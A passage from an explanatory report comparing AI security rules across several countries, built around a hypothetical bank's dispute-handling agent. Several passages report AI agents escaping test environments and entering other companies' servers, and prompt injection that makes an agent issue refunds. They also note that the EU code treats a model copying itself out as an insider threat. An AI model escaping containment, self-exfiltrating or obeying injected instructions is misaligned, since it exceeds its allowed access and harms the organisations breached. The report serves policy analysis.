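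Changes to the model are a bigger problem. The device maker tests a particular version, and the FDA bases its decision on those tests. The agency can approve some future changes in advance, but the maker has to describe them and explain how it will test them. The maker can't do that for an update the model's developer hasn't announced.

Sixty days' notice of a model's withdrawal wouldn't be enough either. A device maker first has to test the replacement, and the FDA then aims to decide on the most common type of application within 90 days of review. The maker needs a contract that guarantees the same version for years, or an open model it can run itself.

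A hospital that uses a model only to draft discharge letters will usually fall outside the device rules. But American health-privacy law (HIPAA) directly binds companies that handle patient records on a hospital's behalf. A developer that does this must tell the hospital about a breach of unsecured records within 60 days, compared with six hours under the Reserve Bank's rules.

Operators in all these sectors may eventually get common guidance from NIST. In April 2026 it published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile of its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023 that covers reliability and fairness as well as security. The planned profile is separate from the Cyber AI Profile. The note only describes what NIST intends to write, so a grid company or hospital can't yet use the profile to set terms for a supplier.

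### When every bank depends on the same model

Even a perfect contract protects only one customer. Suppose 50 Indian banks use the same model to handle disputes, each with an hourly refund limit of 200,000 rupees. A fraudster who finds wording that fools the model could take ten million rupees from them in an hour. Each bank would see only a small loss within its limit, and only the developer could see the pattern across banks.

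The banks' fallback plans could also fail at the same time. If all 50 banks chose the same second developer and each had 10,000 disputes a day, that developer would suddenly receive 500,000 extra disputes a day. Two developers may rent machines from the same cloud company, in which case one outage could stop both models.

Failures at outside suppliers caused about 29% of the 3,383 major technology incidents that EU financial firms reported in 2025, according to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish First Annual Report On Major ICT-related Incidents Under DORA*. Two-thirds of all the incidents caused little or no disruption. The figures cover every kind of technology, so they don't show how often AI models fail, but a model provider is one more supplier whose service can go down. In autumn 2026, a Google Cloud outage affected several European firms for hours and a Microsoft outage lasted a full day, according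 to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial regulators supervise critical technology suppliers directly. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. According to Mondaq's *ESAs Publish List Of Critical ICT Third Party Service Providers*, regulators combine these registers to assess how important each supplier is, which essential functions it supports and how easily firms could replace it. No individual bank could do this analysis, because it can't see other banks' contracts.

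Britain has a similar system, in which the Treasury designates critical suppliers and three financial regulators oversee them. The Treasury has designated nine companies so far. It named the first four, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, in July 2026. BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 followed on 17 November, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026).

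Neither the EU's list of 19 suppliers nor the British list includes a company that specialises in AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both include Google's cloud business, which sells access to the company's Gemini models. Gemini may still fall outside British supervision, because oversight there covers only the systemic services a company provides to the financial sector, as HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026) explains.

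This will probably change. Marc Andries, who directs the EU's joint oversight, told Reuters that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, though he gave no date. In Britain, Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that as financial companies use more AI, the government may need to designate specific AI firms, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*.

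Designation would let regulators see the shared risk but give them limited power to reduce it. Under DORA, they can inspect a supplier and fine it for withholding information, up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day it refuses. They can only recommend that it fix a weakness. If it ignores the recommendation, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using the service, which would be hard to do if most firms depended on it.

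Supervision also doesn't certify that a supplier is safe. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* explains that designation is different from authorisation, and that banks remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. EU regulators have only begun to include AI in their examinations of critical suppliers. The European Supervisory Authorities' July statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), sets out plans to examine in 2027 how well those suppliers are prepared for AI-related threats. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* notes that the statement places no new legal duties on suppliers.

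The Reserve Bank could get much of the same information without a new law. Its directions already require every bank to assess its dependence on a few suppliers and keep a database of its technology outsourcing that supervisors can consult. The Reserve Bank could ask each bank which model it uses, which cloud company hosts it and what the fallback is, then combine the answers. It could also hold an exercise in which the most widely used model is unavailable for a day, to find out how many banks turn to the same replacement.

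## Meeting the rules of the EU, Britain, Singapore, China and others

A developer that sells one model worldwide has to deal with governments besides its own and India's. If the bank used its dispute agent at branches in Frankfurt, London and Singapore, and the developer also had customers in Japan and South Korea, the two companies would face rules or recommendations from the EU and four countries outside it. The EU can impose the largest fines, while the British and Singaporean documents on AI security carry no penalty.

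### What the EU asks of frontier developers

The EU's AI Act regulates models and uses separately. Article 55 covers "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's nearest equivalent to frontier models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Any developer that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. These duties began in August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

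Because "adequate" is vague, the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed it in full, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. None of the six Chinese companies that American agencies accused of distillation is on the list. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Meta hasn't signed either. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 55 and find another way to prove that they do.

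### The code's security goal

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the most detailed government-backed list of safeguards for model weights outside the United States. A developer first sets a "Security Goal", which names the attackers it intends to withstand and must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. It then chooses safeguards to meet the goal.

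The code's own list of safeguards includes a register of every device that holds the weights, encryption in storage and transit, background checks, limits on output and a review, at least every six months, of who has access. A developer can replace a listed safeguard with another that achieves the same objective, but must explain the change in its Model Report, which goes to the Commission's AI Office before the model goes on sale. The report also covers how far the safeguards match outside guidance, such as RAND's.

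An earlier draft of the code may have been stricter. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a template from an American organisation that evaluates AI models, appears to follow one of the drafts and required at least RAND's SL3. Under the final text, a developer could leave state hackers out of its security goal if it didn't expect them to attack. That would be hard to justify for a leading model, but the AI Office would have to challenge the omission.

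Two exceptions weaken the chapter further. The security commitments don't cover a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. This is sensible, since a thief would gain little, but a developer could lose its legal reason to guard a model as soon as a competitor publishes a better one. Developers also need outside security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, which they judge for themselves. The rules for testing a model's dangerous abilities are stricter, as developers normally have to bring in outside evaluators. The code suggests that at least 20 business days is enough time for most tests.

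The code deals better with agents that act without instructions. It lists loss of control among the four risks that every signatory must assess, and it counts a model that tries to copy itself outside the company as an insider threat. Developers must therefore isolate models during testing as well as vet their staff.

### The AI Office's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce Article 55 only since 2 August 2026. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. But the AI Office says its first choice is to talk with developers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

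The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents were the office's first serious test. In October it asked both companies for information. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies.

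The companies have a reasonable legal defence because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

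Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions". However, the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to enter other companies' servers. The Commission would have a stronger case wherever the model was already on sale when it misbehaved. It could also argue that the companies assessed their risks badly. By signing the code, both promised to manage risks throughout development, including before release.

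The AI Office may not have enough people for many such cases. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the office's AI safety unit to have 100 staff. A Commission official told Soares in July that it had 38. In their statement, reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs also warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations could soon cover hundreds of models. They had written the chapter for five to 15 developers. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or sets priorities, the office could spend its time on models well behind the frontier.

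### High-risk uses, late standards and the Cyber Resilience Act

Article 15 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which the Act mostly defines by their use. These systems must resist attacks including data poisoning, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and theft of confidential information. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list, but handling payment disputes isn't, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the bank's agent in Frankfurt. The agent would be high-risk if the bank let it decide who gets an overdraft.

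These duties were due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as Pinsent Masons reported. The delay became law in Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The delay doesn't affect Article 55. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the same amendments gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement.

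One reason for the delay was that the supporting standards weren't ready. A company that follows a "harmonised" European standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. The standard for Article 15 is still a draft. Public consultation on the draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026) from CEN and CENELEC, the two main European standards bodies, ended on 14 July. For each kind of attack, it has measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the problem. About 11 pages cover five older categories of attack, such as data poisoning, but no more than about one page covers threats specific to generative AI, so a bank looking for help with prompt injection will probably need another source.

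To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to skip the usual final vote if the consultation goes well. The drafters then leave comments from the consultation for the next edition, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the cybersecurity standard takes this route, companies could get a thin first version and start building to it just as the drafters begin to revise it.

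The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on the security of products such as routers, phones and downloadable software. Its main duties start on 11 December 2027, and makers that break the central ones risk fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover. A model that customers reach only through an API will usually fall outside it. But if the developer sells a desktop app that can't work without the model, the law covers the app and the remote processing behind it. The maker must handle vulnerabilities for a support period of normally at least five years, longer than any frontier model has stayed competitive.

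### Britain's code and the standard that grew from it

Britain published a code of practice for the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. The UK government's *Government response on cyber security for AI* confirms that the code is voluntary. The government then took the text to ETSI, a European standards body with members worldwide, to turn it into a global standard. ETSI adopted the resulting standard, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), on 8 December 2025, and national standards bodies in Europe had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it. Companies don't have to follow it unless a law or contract requires them to.

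The standard has 13 principles, from staff training to the disposal of old models, and says which kind of company is responsible for each. This suits the bank and the developer better than NIST's draft profile, because it divides the work between them. For example:

| Subject | The developer | The bank |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the model | Should retest after a major update and offer early access to new versions | Must tell users before it updates a model |
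| Training data | Must record where public data came from | Must justify in writing any use of a poorly documented model |
| Access to other systems | Must give the AI only the permissions it needs | The same |
| Threats that nobody can fix | Must tell the bank | Must tell users |

The last row would be hard to apply to prompt injection. The developer should warn the bank about it. But ETSI recommends that warnings describe the risk in detail, and a detailed warning to the bank's customers would also reach the fraudsters among them. The bank could reasonably tell customers only that the agent makes mistakes and how to appeal.

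The standard is weakest on model weights. Only one provision mentions them, and it requires "proportionate protections" where the weights could be confidential. A developer could meet that requirement with anything from a password to an isolated data centre. Such broad wording is understandable in a baseline that also has to work for a small firm with a spam filter, but a government could learn almost nothing from a certificate of compliance about whether a spy could steal a frontier model.

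ETSI says companies should support "affected entities" after an incident, but mistakenly defines these as people and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. Taken literally, this excludes the payment processor whose records the bank's agent read. The drafters presumably meant people who don't use the system themselves.

Britain's testing of frontier models is voluntary too, because its AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, can't force a developer to hand one over. The government is giving the institute another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for the handful of companies that build the most powerful systems. By December 2026 it had not passed them, and ministers were arguing against acting alone.

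### Singapore

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures. Alston & Bird's *Singapore Cybersecurity Agency Publishes Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* explains that the agency advises organisations to protect a system throughout its life instead of hardening only the model.

On 17 June 2026 Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) published its addendum *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), after consulting the public the year before. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA’s Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) confirms that this version is final and its measures are voluntary. Singapore finished its security guidance on agents while NIST's overlays for agents were still unwritten. The guidance is for "system owners", so at the Singapore branch it is mainly relevant to the bank. An American developer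 could ignore it without breaking any rule, though its customers may ask for help following it.

### China

China requires generative AI services to pass government security checks before launch, as Mint notes. Under measures in force since August 2023, the requirement covers services offered to the public in mainland China that could influence public opinion. Providers must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. The measures exempt models that a company develops or uses only internally.

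The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", and China's checks and supporting standards mostly concern a model's output rather than hacking. The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025 and is based on a February 2024 technical document. That document listed 31 risks, most of them kinds of content, such as calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company had to check at least 4,000 pieces of training data by hand, and 96% had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones.

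These tests set exact numbers, so they are easier to check than the EU's requirement for "adequate" protection. But a model could pass every test and still issue a refund because a complaint contained an instruction to do so. A developer with excellent security could also fail because its model discussed Chinese politics too freely.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 and mentions AI for the first time. The new article commits the state to supporting AI research and improving the monitoring of risks, but gives developers no specific control to apply. The amendments also raised fines for network operators, to as much as 10 million yuan for the most serious breaches, and widened the law's reach over foreigners who endanger the country's cybersecurity. An official but non-binding governance framework from September 2025 discusses people losing control of AI.

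### Japan and South Korea

Japan's 2025 AI law relies on cooperation, letting the government investigate problems and advise companies but setting no fines. The most useful Japanese document for the bank is the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), which extends NIST's incident guide to AI. It defines an AI incident as unexpected behaviour by the system that departs from ethical or safety standards by more than society or the organisation will tolerate. An agent splitting refunds could therefore count as an incident even if no attacker was involved. The guide also sorts systems by whether their operator can observe and control them. The bank can stop its agent but can't see why the model acted, which the institute calls "Limited Observation". The institute warns that operators in this position tend to overreact, for example by shutting down a whole service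 because they can't find the faulty part.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is binding and applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market. Developers of systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that meet further criteria must identify and reduce risks throughout each system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Larger foreign companies need a representative in the country. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. An order to suspend a service would matter far more to a frontier developer than such a trivial fine.

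### International standards

A certificate under the International Organization for Standardization's system is the evidence most likely to be accepted everywhere. Three documents are relevant, and each has a different purpose.

| Standard | What it covers | Can a company get a certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | How an organisation manages information security, with 93 reference controls | Yes |
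| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI, including its effects on people, its data and its suppliers | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Threats specific to AI systems, such as data poisoning, and ways to deal with them | No, because it is written as guidance |

ISO/IEC 27090 has the most technical advice on attacks against a model and how to defend against them, but it was still a formal draft in 2025. The two certificates show that a company has a process for finding and treating risks, but not that the treatment would stop a capable attacker. A company chooses which parts of its business an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers, so the bank should check that the developer's certificate covers the machines that hold the weights and not just its offices.

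### The rules side by side

The official who spoke to Mint described CERT-In's guidelines as "up to global ISO standards", and the countries recommend many of the same safeguards. They differ much more over whom their rules bind and what happens to a company that adopts none of the safeguards.

| Rules | Whom they bind | Trigger | Are weights mentioned? | Do an agent's own actions count? | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
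|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India: CERT-In's AI audit guidelines | Auditors, and indirectly the organisations they audit | Use | Only in CERT-In's separate AIBOM guidance | Yes, through extra checks on agents | The organisation or an empanelled auditor | None for the organisation |
| United States: NIST's AI documents | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | Contract | Yes | Yes, as control incidents | Usually the customer | Depends on the contract |
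| California: SB 53 | Frontier developers | Training compute, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | Yes, if unreleased | Only where they threaten grave harm | Mainly the developer | $1 million per violation |
| EU: Article 55 and the code | Developers of the most capable models | Training compute or capability | Yes, in the code | Yes, as loss of control | The AI Office and outside evaluators | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
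| EU: Article 15, from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Use | No | Not specifically | Usually the provider, then national authorities | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Britain: code and ETSI standard | Nobody | Choice | Once | Partly, through permissions and monitoring | The organisation or testers it hires | None |
| Singapore: guidelines and addendum | Nobody | Choice | As part of the model | Yes, in the addendum | The organisation | None |
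| China: generative AI measures | Companies serving the mainland public | Influence on public opinion | Not a main subject | Not specifically | The company, then the internet regulator | Suspension, plus fines under other laws |
| Japan: incident guide | Nobody | Choice | Not a main subject | Yes | The organisation | None |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Developers of the largest systems | Training compute and other criteria | No | Only as part of general risk management | The developer, which reports to the ministry | 30 million won |

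Rules triggered by use mostly place duties on the bank, while those triggered by training compute place them on the developer. Neither kind covers the link between bank and developer well. ETSI's standard comes closest, since it calls for developers to support the companies that deploy their models.

### Evidence that both companies can reuse

The bank and the developer can reuse work from one country in the others. The bank's Indian audit file would cover a good part of what it needs in London and Singapore.

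| Evidence from the Indian case | Where else it helps | What the companies would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The AIBOM and the list of the agent's tools and accounts | Britain and Singapore | The branch's own systems |
| Tests with old disputes and injected complaints | Britain and Singapore, and the EU if the agent becomes high-risk | New tests in German, and with local payment rules |
| Logs and the timeline of the login to the payment processor | Any country that asks about past incidents | Each authority's form and definition |
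| An assessor's report on the developer's security | Everywhere, as supporting evidence | Proof that it covers the weights |
| The developer's controls for weights, matched to NIST's catalogue | California and the EU | A Security Goal and a full Model Report |

The test results would be the most valuable to share. If the bank's report is detailed enough, an assessor in Singapore can judge the results without repeating the tests.

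Logs are harder to move between countries than test results. The Reserve Bank wants Indian payment data kept in India, and EU privacy law restricts sending German customers' data abroad. The bank may therefore need a separate store of logs for each region. Its investigators could then struggle to notice that the same fraudster was practising in Frankfurt before attacking in Mumbai. They could still compare masked records, such as the wording of suspicious complaints without the customers' names.

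### When two governments want different things

The most serious conflict is over access to the model. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself if a developer's documents aren't enough or its scientific panel issues an alert. It can ask for access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a developer that refuses, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In June 2026, however, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two models. A European official testing one of them would have been a foreign national, so a developer in that position would have to break one government's order or get an exemption from the other.

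The United States could prevent this by exempting foreign regulators who test a model under agreed security conditions. It has little reason to grant that exemption without getting something in return, but it might do so in exchange for access to the test results.

Secret tests create a similar problem. A developer that has signed the EU code must include all relevant evaluation results in its Model Report, but the NSA's benchmark of hacking ability is classified. The developer may not be allowed to share its score, or even to know it in detail. The code accepts "proxy evaluations for classified materials", so the developer could run an unclassified test of similar skills and report that result instead.

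Giving evaluators access to a model can also weaken its security. They often need a version with few safeguards, which is the version most useful to criminals. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026), Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers. If ten governments did the same, a developer would have to vet dozens of outsiders, even though RAND advises developers to give fewer of their own staff access to the weights. The code offers a better way because it lets evaluators work through an API or on the developer's own hardware, and a government rarely needs a copy of the weights to find out what a model can do.

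Martino Lena makes a different objection, that access alone won't reveal the judgments behind a safety claim, such as when a developer decided to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. It would also help countries compare results, since two regulators could otherwise receive identical test scores and not know that one developer had stopped testing after a day.

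China's rules create a conflict that better paperwork can't solve. To sell there, the American developer would probably have to train a separate version that refuses political questions, and testing that version would provide little evidence about the one the bank uses. The developer would also have to show an American frontier model to Chinese officials before launch, which the US government would be unlikely to welcome. The developer in this example avoids the problem by not selling in China.

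### Binding rules, voluntary standards or a common baseline

The fullest recent case for binding rules is *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee of Britain's House of Commons. It argues that people won't adopt AI they don't trust, and that agents' escapes from test environments have damaged that trust. Developers told the committee that they wouldn't release unsafe models. But according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them. The committee wants a new regulator that could demand independent checks, pause risky training and stop a release.

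Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, replied that no single country can legislate these risks away. He warned that Britain could lose access to the best models if it forced developers to accept tests, according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He considers having a regulator with "no one to regulate" as bad as having developers and no rules.

His warning is plausible for a medium-sized market, but the EU's experience counts against it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code and continued to sell in Europe under a law with much larger penalties than any proposed in Britain. Britain is a smaller market, so a developer might be quicker to leave. But developers already work voluntarily with its testing institute, which would make compulsory tests easier to introduce. The EU hasn't yet fined a frontier developer, though, and companies may be less willing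 to stay when it does.

Voluntary standards can be specific without putting a small company out of business. Their record on speed is mixed, although supporters say they can keep up with the technology. Singapore produced its guidance on agents fairly quickly, but NIST's overlays, which are also voluntary, are further behind than the EU's code, which experts drafted in about nine months. Staff and deadlines seem to matter more for speed than whether a document is binding.

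Voluntary commitments also didn't stop the incidents of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the EU code and had testing agreements with the American government when their agents entered other organisations' systems. Article 55 already applied and didn't prevent the incidents either, but the EU couldn't fine anyone under it until August, so they are a poor test of an enforceable rule.

A common international baseline would reduce the duplicated work. techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* says that ETSI's text builds on the UK code and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, so it already has some support outside Europe. The chairs of the EU code's safety chapter hoped their text could become a starting point for global standards. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the country's G20 presidency to seek agreement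 on safeguards, including prompt incident reporting.

Governments risk agreeing only on the least demanding text. ETSI's one sentence on weights is acceptable to everybody because it requires little. A single baseline would serve the bank and other deployers well, since least privilege, logging and retesting are good practice in both Mumbai and Frankfurt. Governments need a separate and much stricter requirement for the few developers whose weights a foreign state might steal. It should be binding, because a developer that spends too little on security saves money while other people suffer most of the harm.

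Governments may find it easier to agree on evidence than on law. They could accept the same format for test reports and the same kind of assessor's statement on the weights, while keeping their own penalties. A few trusted institutes could then test each model once, on the developer's hardware, and share the results with the regulators that need them. China would probably stay outside this arrangement at first, and the United States would have to decide how much of its secret testing to share.
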